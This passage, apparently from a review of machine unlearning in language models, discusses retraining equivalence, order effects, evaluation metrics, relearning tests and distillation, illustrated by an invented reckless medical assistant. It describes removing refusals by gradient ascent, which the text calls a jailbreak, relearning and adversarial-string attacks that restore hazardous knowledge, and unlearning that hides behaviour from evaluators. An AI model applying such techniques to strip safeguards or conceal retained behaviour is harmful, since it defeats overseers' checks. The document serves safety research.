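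If a developer had added the documents about bad choices, the reference would be the unfiltered model. Retraining without the documents would lower the final rate from 48% to 41% if they had been added at the end of pretraining, but raise it from 27% to 41% if they had been included throughout. The developer therefore couldn't predict from the texts alone whether the reference model would be an improvement.

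Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. They trained only one model on each mixture because a single run cost about $35,000. Their error margins reflect changes in question wording and option order, not variation between training runs. The difference between 27% and 41% is large, but nobody has yet shown that it would recur if the training were repeated.

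Their measure is also crude. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% before post-training is weak evidence of a harmful disposition. When the prompt didn't mention that the model was an AI, the benefit of filtering, measured after post-training, shrank to four points (35% without filtering and 31% with it). Before post-training, the filtered model also chose more answers indicating psychopathy and similar traits on a personality test than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the filtered model's poor grasp of how an AI is supposed to behave, which brought its answers closer to chance.

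The best result came from adding documents about good choices. Models trained on them made far fewer bad choices, even on the textbook scenarios, which the documents didn't cover. Removing discussion of AI as well brought no consistent further improvement after post-training. Retraining equivalence doesn't allow for added data, because its reference model, A(D ∖ S), is always trained on less than D. No choice of forget set would make the 12% model in the last row the reference for the unfiltered model.

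### When the reference model is harmless

The retrained model is most likely to be harmless when the harm depends on precise knowledge found in a small, recognisable group of documents, as in the biology experiments. It is also a reasonable target when the data that caused the harm was added late, to a model that already behaved well. In the emergent misalignment experiments, for example, leaving out the insecure code gives back the original GPT-4o.

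The retrained model is a poor target for removing a tendency that can be learned from many sources, because it will still learn the tendency from the rest of the data. It is an even worse target if later safety training relies on the model having seen what it should avoid. Suppose an assistant's pretraining data includes reckless posts from a health forum, and its developer later uses DPO to teach it careful advice. The retrained model would go through the same DPO without having been trained on the posts. It might be more careful as a result, or it might respond less to the DPO, like Li and colleagues' clean model. The developer would have to retrain the model to find out, even though the standard was meant to spare developers from retraining.

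### The same data in a different order

Even a developer who would accept any behaviour from the retrained model has to know which model that is. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that training in stages creates a problem here. Two developers can train on the same datasets in different orders and end up with different models. Yu and colleagues ask whether both developers, using the same unlearning method on the same forget set, can arrive at the model retrained without that set.

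The argument concerns local methods, which use only the forget set and the gradients computed on it. Gradient ascent and NPO are both local in their basic forms. Most methods practical for large models build on one of these, although many also train on examples of what the model should retain.

The proof covers linear regression, in which a model's prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Each training stage fits one dataset and penalises movement away from the weights left by the previous stage, so the final weights depend on the order. Both models then undergo gradient ascent on the forget set.

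A model with a single weight θ is enough to show what happens. Let its prediction be θ, and let the one example in the forget set have the answer y. The loss is (θ − y)², so a step of gradient ascent with step size η gives

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + 2η(θₜ₋₁ − y).

Let θ′ be the weight of the second model. Subtracting its equation from the first removes y and leaves

θₜ − θ′ₜ = (1 + 2η)(θₜ₋₁ − θ′ₜ₋₁).

If η is 0.05, the gap grows by 10% a step, so a gap of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps (0.01 × 1.1⁵⁰). No single target can then lie within 0.5 of both predictions.

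With many weights, let Δ₀ be the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, and let the matrix X hold the inputs of the k forget examples. After t steps the difference is

Δₜ = (I + (2η/k) XᵀX)ᵗ Δ₀.

The part of Δ₀ that affects predictions on the forget set grows exponentially, while the rest stays constant. Yu and colleagues prove that the growing part is nonzero when the data come from continuous distributions, and that it shows up in predictions on a large enough test set. After enough steps, at least one of the two models must fall outside any tolerance an evaluator sets.

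The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because gradient ascent would eventually miss the target even with only one training order. In the same example, the distance between the prediction and the forgotten answer also grows by 10% a step:

θₜ − y = 1.1ᵗ(θ₀ − y).

Suppose the first model starts 0.05 from the forgotten answer and the second starts 0.06 from it, which gives the gap of 0.01. After 50 steps they are about 5.9 and 7.0 away. If the retrained model is 1 away, both passed it much earlier. The first came close after about 31 steps and the second after about 30, so a developer who knew the target could have stopped each one in time. With many weights, usually no single stopping point would make every prediction right. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the models would already have separated by the time a sensible developer stopped, which is what matters in practice.

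### Unlearning refusals

Yu and colleagues studied this question in five language models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 14B. They fine-tuned each in four stages: instruction following, facts about invented authors from TOFU, school mathematics and refusals. The refusal stage used 4,500 answers to unsafe questions, all beginning with an apology. They made four versions of each model that differed only in whether the refusal stage came first, second, third or last. They then used gradient ascent, NPO and a variant of NPO to unlearn the refusals.

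The forget set was thus a behaviour the developer had taught on purpose. Yu and colleagues point out that unlearning it amounts to a jailbreak, and say they chose it only to study the effect of training history. The model retrained without this stage is still a good example of a reference model that is easy to define but harmful to match, because it has never learned to refuse.

The table shows some of the results after one pass of gradient ascent through the forget set. A larger fall in log-probability means the refusals became rarer.

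| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 3.1 8B: fall in log-probability of refusals | Qwen2.5 14B: fall in log-probability of refusals | Qwen2.5 14B: change in mathematics accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 0.1 | +5.9 |
| Second | 7.2 | 1.4 | −7.5 |
| Third | 8.2 | 2.7 | −22.5 |
| Last | 2.9 | −0.9 | +0.7 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, gradient ascent even made refusals slightly more probable. The side effects varied just as much. Mathematics accuracy rose under one order and fell by more than 20 points under another. Some versions of the smaller Llama models made nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged within a few steps, so a developer couldn't have predicted the difference by testing them beforehand.

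A second experiment is closer to what the developer of the reckless assistant wants to do. Yu and colleagues wrote 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two harmful answers that differed only in wording. They trained six copies of Llama 3.2 3B on the three kinds of answer one after another, each copy in a different order, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the harmful wordings. In four of the six models, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, both harmful wordings became less likely and ended up less likely than the refusal. Whether the method removed one wording or the behaviour behind it therefore depended on the order of earlier training, and a developer who downloads someone else's model may not know that order.

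### Whether each order could have its own target

Yu and colleagues conclude that retraining equivalence is ill-posed for local unlearning methods. One reply is that they assume two models trained on the same data in different orders must reach the same target. The usual definition fixes the training algorithm, including the order of the data. A model trained on A and then B would therefore be compared with one retrained in that order, and a model trained on B and then A with one retrained in the opposite order. The two unlearned models could then differ without either having failed.

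This reply works against the theorem, but not against the main experiment. The refusal stage came at a different point in each of the four versions, but the other three stages always ran in the same order, with instructions first, then invented authors, then mathematics. Leaving out the refusals therefore gives all four versions the same reference model, even if the definition includes the order of training. A sound method would have brought the versions together, but these methods left them far apart.

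The experiment with two harmful wordings supports the same conclusion. Removing the unlearned wording from the six orders leaves only two distinct orders, each shared by three models. Since two models lost both wordings and four lost only one, at least one group of three contained both outcomes.

Most of the versions Yu and colleagues tested must have missed their target, unless the tolerance was wide enough to cover differences of 20 points in mathematics accuracy. The results don't show how far any version was from its target, because Yu and colleagues never trained the reference models.

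A method also can't rely on the forget set alone for the simpler reason that the right answer depends on the data that remain. Suppose a model's only weight is the average of its training numbers. The sets {2, 4, 6} and {2, 6} both give the weight 4. After deleting the 6, the first set gives 3 and the second gives 2. A method that is given only the weight 4 and the forget set {6} can't give the right answer for both, even though each training set has a clear target.

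The difficulty therefore lies in reaching the target, and methods with more information may avoid it. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for deletion during training, such as SISA, and methods with formal guarantees, such as that of Neel and colleagues. They argue that a developer can have any two of three properties, but not all three: matching a retrained model, using only the forget set, and not needing to know the training history. A company that holds its own data and training records could use the retained data or the training history, though training on enough of the retained data is expensive. Someone who has only the published weights and a few examples of bad advice would have to give up matching a retrained model.

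### Choices hidden in "without"

Fixing the order doesn't fully define the retrained model. When O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues removed documents, they repeated some of the remaining ones so that every model was trained on the same amount of text. Tice and colleagues' filtered model was trained on 453.5 billion unique tokens in the main stage of pretraining, and repeats brought the total to 500 billion. They could equally have stopped at 453.5 billion. Both models would be "retrained without" the same documents, but the one with repeats would have had more training, and the deletion request doesn't determine which is the reference.

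The definition also requires a distribution of retrained models. The competition described by Liu used 512 retrained networks. At $35,000 each, 512 models like those of Tice and colleagues would cost about $18 million, and those models are far smaller than current commercial ones. The target may be well defined in theory, but in practice an evaluator will have at most one sample from it.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) responds to this problem by replacing the retrained model with a statistical independence condition that an auditor can test. It describes definitions based on a retrained model as "generally not auditable" and proves that its own condition, together with a limit on how much usefulness the model loses, implies approximate unlearning. This could help with deletion requests, but it doesn't help a developer for whom the retrained model was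 the wrong target, because an easier way to certify a match with that model leaves the target unchanged.

### Data and weights don't determine each other

An evaluator can't avoid these choices by inspecting the weights, since the forging attack described earlier lets the same weights pass as trained with or without the deleted data. Thudi and colleagues add that an auditor would find a forged log hard to reject. Repeating a training step never gives exactly the recorded weights, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the auditor has to accept small discrepancies, and a forged step needs only to stay within that margin. This matters less for behaviour removal than it might seem, since the same weights produce the same behaviour however they were trained. But it does mean that a model can match one trained without the reckless advice and still give that advice.

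Conversely, the same answers can teach different behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* describes training GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with correct answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. Another run used the same questions and answers but put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish." before each question. When tested without that sentence, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. Training with a sentence about capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish in ordinary type.

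Another experiment used a dataset in which half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half included the sentence about Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

*Inoculation Prompting* argues that training changes a model most when the answers are ones it was unlikely to give. If the prompt already asks for Spanish, the model is likely to answer in Spanish anyway, so training puts little pressure on it to speak Spanish everywhere. The prompt has to describe the trait. For insecure code, a sentence about code with subtle errors prevented broad misalignment, but a similar sentence that only mentioned writing code did not.

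A second paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* reports a comparable result from training on answers that were both playful and brief. Training with an instruction to be brief kept nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. The effect isn't easy to control, though. In one test, the instruction was so strong that training moved the model away from the trait.

These experiments do technically change the dataset, because the prompt is part of each training example. But a developer looking for the source of a behaviour usually looks at the answers, and here the answers alone didn't determine what the model would learn. The full source set of Triantafillou and colleagues has the same weakness. If it contains every example that displays a behaviour, it contains the Spanish answers in both runs, although only one run produced a model that speaks Spanish by default.

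Removing harmful-looking text from the training data and retraining can make a model more misaligned. In one experiment, researchers put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code. The resulting model still wrote insecure code, but it was much less misaligned than one trained on the same code without the sentence. Training on answers that expressed unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced some misalignment, and adding the sentence had a similar effect there. A developer who searched this training data for harmful text would find that sentence first, but retraining without it would bring the misalignment back.

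Besides the model retrained without the insecure code, the developer could target a model trained on all of it, with the prompts rewritten to include an explanation. This model keeps whatever the code was meant to teach, but retraining equivalence doesn't allow it as a reference because no examples have been removed. Models trained with a sentence like "You write insecure code" in the prompt could also still become broadly misaligned when that sentence appeared at test time, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

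## What tests can show that a behaviour is gone

The developer of the reckless assistant can check an unlearned model in four ways. It can measure how much the model's outputs differ from those of a retrained model, count harmful answers to varied prompts, train the model further to see how soon the behaviour returns, or look for traces of the behaviour in the model's internal activity. These tests can lead to different conclusions about whether the same model still has the behaviour.

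In the invented example from earlier, the assistant gave reckless advice in 30% of its answers to medical questions because its fine-tuning data included 1,000 reckless dialogues. Suppose an unlearning method cuts the rate to 0.1%, and the developer, having found all 1,000 dialogues, also repeats the fine-tuning without them to produce a control model with a rate of 2%. For the relearning test, the developer trains both models on new reckless dialogues and counts how many it takes to raise each model's rate to 20%.

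| Test | Original | Unlearned | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless answers | 30% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Distance from the control's outputs | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0 |
| New reckless dialogues needed to reach a rate of 20% | 0 | 40 | 400 |
| Accuracy of a classifier applied to internal activity | 93% | 90% | 89% |

### Distance from a retrained model

Measuring distance serves the two views that define success by a reference model. Membership inference is a narrow test of this kind. The broader comparison that Cho and colleagues made, using text from both models, is called FADE. If the retrained model gives an answer x the probability p_R(x) and the unlearned model gives it p_U(x), then

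FADE = E_{x ∼ p_R}[log(p_R(x)/p_U(x))] + E_{x ∼ p_U}[log(p_U(x)/p_R(x))].

The result is zero if the models agree on every answer, and it has no upper limit. Cho and colleagues also measured the distance between separately retrained models, which is the lowest score a method can realistically reach. They tested five methods on TOFU's invented authors with Llama 3.1 8B, and none came close to that score.

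One question was about the profession of an invented author's father. Three models retrained without the answer made similar guesses, giving "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a probability of between 15% and 41%. Every unlearned model gave it less than one in 100 million. Three of the unlearning methods produced a model that repeated the same word over and over. Another produced a model that sometimes replied that it didn't know, which a retrained model would almost never do.

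Cho and colleagues developed FADE because TOFU's own score relies on a few fixed sample answers. That score is the logarithm of a p-value, so zero is best. Gradient ascent on 1% of TOFU's fictional authors improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still reproduced word for word answers it was supposed to have forgotten. The −5.03 was calculated with reworded answers, and with the original wording the score was −31.05.

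For the reckless assistant, the developer can sort answers into just two classes, reckless and careful. If two models give reckless advice at rates p and q, the distance between them is

(p − q) · log[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))].

This gives a distance of 0.85 for the original assistant and 0.06 for the unlearned one, which is above zero only because the unlearned assistant is safer than the control. But if the developer had found only 50 of the 1,000 dialogues, the retrained model would have a rate of 29%. The distance would then be 1.74 for the unlearned assistant and 0.0005 for the original. A small distance is evidence that a behaviour is gone only if the developer has already checked that the retrained model lacks it.

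### Harmful answers to varied prompts

Counting a model's harmful answers tests removal in the behavioural sense and needs no control, but the result depends on the prompts and the form of the answers. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods, criticises an assumption behind methods that alter a model's weights, namely that the model's answers to one held-out set of questions show what it still knows.

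An evaluator who checks only for the suppressed wording can easily overestimate a method's success. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so lowering one raises others. Suppose the assistant answers a question about chest pain with "sleep it off" 50% of the time, with a paraphrase of that advice 30% of the time, and with careful advice 20% of the time. If a method removes the exact phrase and the other answers keep their proportions, paraphrases rise to 60% and careful advice to 40%. The exact phrase no longer appears, but reckless answers have fallen only from 80% to 60%.

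Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this the squeezing effect. They argue that the probability moves mainly to answers that were already likely, which are often paraphrases. In one example, they used NPO to try to make a model forget which language an invented author writes in. The probability score fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word-overlap score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English." Gradient ascent lowered both scores to zero by making the model repeat the word "always". Li and colleagues therefore had another language model judge whether answers were natural and whether they differed in meaning from the originals. They also proposed suppressing the model's own most confident answers along with the target.

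Test results can also depend on the language of the prompt. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others and may strengthen harmful content in them.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that a test's result can depend on the answer format. They attacked an unlearned model by adding an automatically generated string of text to WMDP's biology questions. The model then scored 53.9% when it chose a letter, but only 26.3% when it wrote out the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on these questions, so an attack could raise the multiple-choice score without recovering much biology knowledge.

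Feng and colleagues also suspect that the added text may supply some of the answers. They calculate that 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, while the correct answers to 55% of the roughly 1,300 questions would take about 1,430, so the answers would fit. But the attack's developers generated the text from fewer than ten questions, so it is unlikely to have contained the answers to the rest. An experiment gives the suspicion more support. A similar string raised the accuracy of a Llama model that had undergone no unlearning from 39.9% to 53.8%. However, Feng and colleagues generated that string with a copy of the model trained on the test questions, which may have made it unusually informative.

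If the assistant's rate stays at 0.1% across many wordings, languages and jailbreaks, it does better than the control on this measure.

### Relearning from loosely related data

Relearning tests use further training to check whether a model that has stopped giving harmful answers still has what produced them. They matter even when users can't fine-tune the model, because the developer's later updates are also further training.

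Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed that the further training doesn't have to contain the forgotten material. They applied unlearning methods to a 7-billion-parameter model to remove hazardous knowledge, then trained it on general public information that covered related subjects but didn't directly answer the test questions. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to 70 questions for relevance.

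| Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on data to keep | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1 | 5.08 |

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then trained it on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger. The model recovered her name more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. Text that omits a name can't teach a model that name, so its return is good evidence that the model had kept it.

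*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that shared sentence structure matters more in these recoveries than shared topic, which plays a limited role. Researchers had first attributed them to topic. Breaking up the repetitive structure of the forget set consistently reduced relearning and sped up forgetting. The assistant's developer should therefore test whether the behaviour returns after further training on harmless dialogues with the same question-and-answer pattern, even if they are about cooking or car repairs.

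### Information left in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined removal for facts that nobody could guess. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The condition means that the weights are no help in predicting the answer.

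Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a relearning test. They divided the facts a model had unlearned into five parts, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. They chose the facts so that knowing some wouldn't help guess the others. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part after this retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

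For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested. This figure overstates the recovery somewhat because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 53%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model has regained about 28 of the original 35 points above chance, which is still about 79% of its knowledge.

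Deeb and Roger got different results for random birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods came close to complete removal if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and is easier to undo. They used only one dataset of this kind, but the difference is a reason to distrust success on TOFU and MUSE, which also add the knowledge by fine-tuning.

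To check that their test could detect hidden facts, researchers built a model known to hide some. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. The researchers acknowledge that a method that hid each fact in a separate place might still pass the test.

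This test works only if the facts are independent, and a behaviour doesn't divide into independent parts. If the developer trained the assistant to be reckless about headaches, it would probably become reckless about chest pain too, whether or not it had been reckless about chest pain before. Deeb and Roger concede a similar limit for capabilities such as programming.

### Two copies with the same outputs

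In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the case most favourable to output-based definitions, in which a model learns directly to copy a retrained one. In their language experiment, they pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a filtered model on the English alone. In their arithmetic experiment, a 300-million-parameter model learned all four operations, while its filtered counterpart learned only addition and subtraction.

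They then trained two students to reproduce the filtered model's next-word probabilities on all the data, including the Korean or the multiplication and division. One started with the weights of the model that had both skills, and the other with random weights. Both learned to match the filtered model's outputs almost exactly.

Finally, Lee and colleagues trained the filtered model and both students on the missing skill for 500 steps. They repeated this at ten learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and compared the models at whichever rate brought the skill back fastest. The student that had started with the skill regained it much faster than the filtered model, while the one that had started with random weights took nearly the same time as the filtered model.

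The general requirement of Yoon and colleagues allows a test of retraining equivalence that compares only outputs. Both students would pass such a test, even though one of them kept much of what it needed for Korean. That student would fail the (ε, δ) definition, which covers every property of a model, including how fast it relearns. Suppose no retrained model regains Korean within a certain number of steps. Under the definition, the chance that unlearning produces a model that does is then at most δ. An evaluator who compares only outputs loses this protection. A behavioural standard has the same weakness unless it allows further training as a way to elicit the behaviour.

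The models were tiny, and Korean and multiplication are capabilities, not propensities. The outputs also matched only on average over the training data, so small differences may have remained. But the two students differed so much in relearning that close agreement on outputs is poor evidence about the weights.

The experiment also suggests a remedy. Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted skill with ordinary unlearning methods, using labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. They then trained a randomly initialised student model to copy the resulting model. The student relearned the skill much more slowly than the model it had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a filtered model. The method worked less well when unlearning had already damaged skills the model was meant to keep.

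Training a new student is expensive, so they also tried starting from a partly damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_U + αβN.

Here θ_U is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise and α sets how much of the old weights to replace. Higher values of α made the model more resistant to relearning but required more training to repair it. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It worked less well on hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, where relearning became slower but the average score on a general-knowledge test fell by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the small amount of training, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

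A developer who used this method on the reckless assistant would also have to test the new student's behaviour. Tang and colleagues found that a preference could pass between different models when the student learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities.

### Why relearning speed needs a control

The unlearned assistant reaches a 20% rate of reckless behaviour after training on 40 reckless dialogues. On its own, this result could mean that the old behaviour is still in the weights, or that any assistant would become this reckless after the same training. The second possibility is realistic, since Paulo and colleagues produced widespread misalignment with about 295 examples of bad career advice in a model that was not misaligned before. Deeb and Roger regard the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with measuring relearning time.

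Feng and colleagues showed that training a model as part of a test can improve its score even when it has no knowledge to recover. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU and so couldn't have known about the dataset's invented authors. After training on questions about some of these authors, the model did significantly better on questions about others. An evaluator who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

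Reteaching can't explain every recovery, however. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an unlearned model scored 29.9% on a test of hazardous biology. After training on five examples from the data it was meant to retain, it scored 62.4%, almost as high as the original model's 64.4%. Five examples are very unlikely to have taught it that much.

A control lets the developer separate the two explanations. Let n(M) be the number of reckless dialogues after which model M reaches the chosen rate. The relearning ratio is

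n(unlearned model) / n(control).

For the assistant, the ratio is 40/400, or 0.1. The unlearned model started farther from 20% than the control did but reached it with a tenth of the training, so something that helps to produce reckless advice has survived in its weights. If the control had needed 45 dialogues, the ratio would have been 0.89, and the result would show little except that recklessness is easy to teach. The developer should repeat the training several times with different settings, because a single pair of runs may differ by chance.

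A ratio of one or more doesn't prove removal either, because some methods are designed to make models harder to fine-tune. Deeb and Roger tested one such model and recovered the information after trying a wide range of training settings.

A developer can use a retrained model as a control without accepting retraining equivalence as the definition of success. The control only shows how much training it takes to make a model reckless when it hasn't learned the habit before. Its 2% rate isn't a target, and the unlearned assistant already does better. A supporter of the behavioural view needs the control, or something close to it, to claim that the behaviour has gone from the weights, but not to claim that users won't receive reckless advice.

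### Inspecting internal activity

Inspecting a model's internal representations seems a more direct way to find out what it retains. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out that existing evaluations rely on indirect measures and don't verify removal from these representations. A common inspection tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the model's activations.

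A probe can miss information that a model still contains. Deeb and Roger discuss RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful prompts. Probes fail to reach high accuracy on models treated with RMU, but jailbreaks can still extract the information. A probe detects only information present in the activations on the evaluator's prompts, and the weights may contain information that does not appear in those activations.

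A probe can also detect something harmless. Suppose the developer trains one probe on the unlearned assistant and another on the control, each to predict from the model's internal activity on a medical question whether the original assistant would have answered recklessly. Guessing would be right half the time. The probes are right 90% of the time on the unlearned assistant and 89% on the control, so they give no real evidence that the habit has survived. Both models may represent how serious the symptoms sound, which a careful assistant needs to do, and this could be enough to predict where the original went wrong.

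The developer would learn more by changing the model's internal activity and observing the effect, as Wang and colleagues did when they strengthened single features in GPT-4o. If a small change made the unlearned assistant reckless but did not do the same to the control, that would support the result of the relearning test. None of the three views defines success by internal activity, so these tests can only support a claim about what the model retains.

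### When nobody can build a control

*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) observes that the retrained model is unavailable in practice, since a developer who had it would not need unlearning. Researchers can still build retrained controls for small models and use them to choose a method. But a method that removes a behaviour from a small model may only hide it in a large one, just as methods that removed birthdays learned in fine-tuning failed on facts learned in pretraining.

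Whether a control is possible depends on the cause of the behaviour. The target models described earlier for traceable, reward-caused and jointly caused behaviours can also serve as controls, though a joint cause gives more than one, and these may relearn at different speeds. A control is much harder to build when the cause is diffuse in pretraining, because leaving out enough data to prevent the behaviour could also make the control less capable, and it might then relearn slowly for that reason alone. Someone who has only the published weights, or who doesn't know the cause, can't build a proper control.

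A relearning test could compare the unlearned model with a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, one of the substitutes Yoon and colleagues suggest, or with another model of similar size that never showed it. It could also use a student trained from random weights to copy the unlearned model, which doesn't require knowing where the behaviour came from. Lee and colleagues found that such students relearned at nearly the same speed as filtered models in some cases, but they didn't test this for a propensity. All these substitutes may differ from the unlearned model in other ways that affect how fast they learn.

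Some evidence is useful even without a substitute. If an assistant is trained on harmless cooking questions and goes back to telling people with chest pain to sleep it off, the cooking questions didn't teach it that advice. The developer should look for specific habits like this, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training in general. Compression can be used in a similar way. Cho and colleagues cite a finding that unlearned knowledge can return when a developer stores the weights with less precision. Rounding the weights can't teach a model anything, so the knowledge must have survived. In both cases, the return of the old behaviour is strong evidence that unlearning failed, but there is only weak evidence of success if it doesn't return.

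Even without a control, the developer can report how much training of a stated kind the model withstood. Whatever the reason, the assistant gives reckless advice again after training on 40 reckless dialogues. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who can write 40 such dialogues can bring the advice back.
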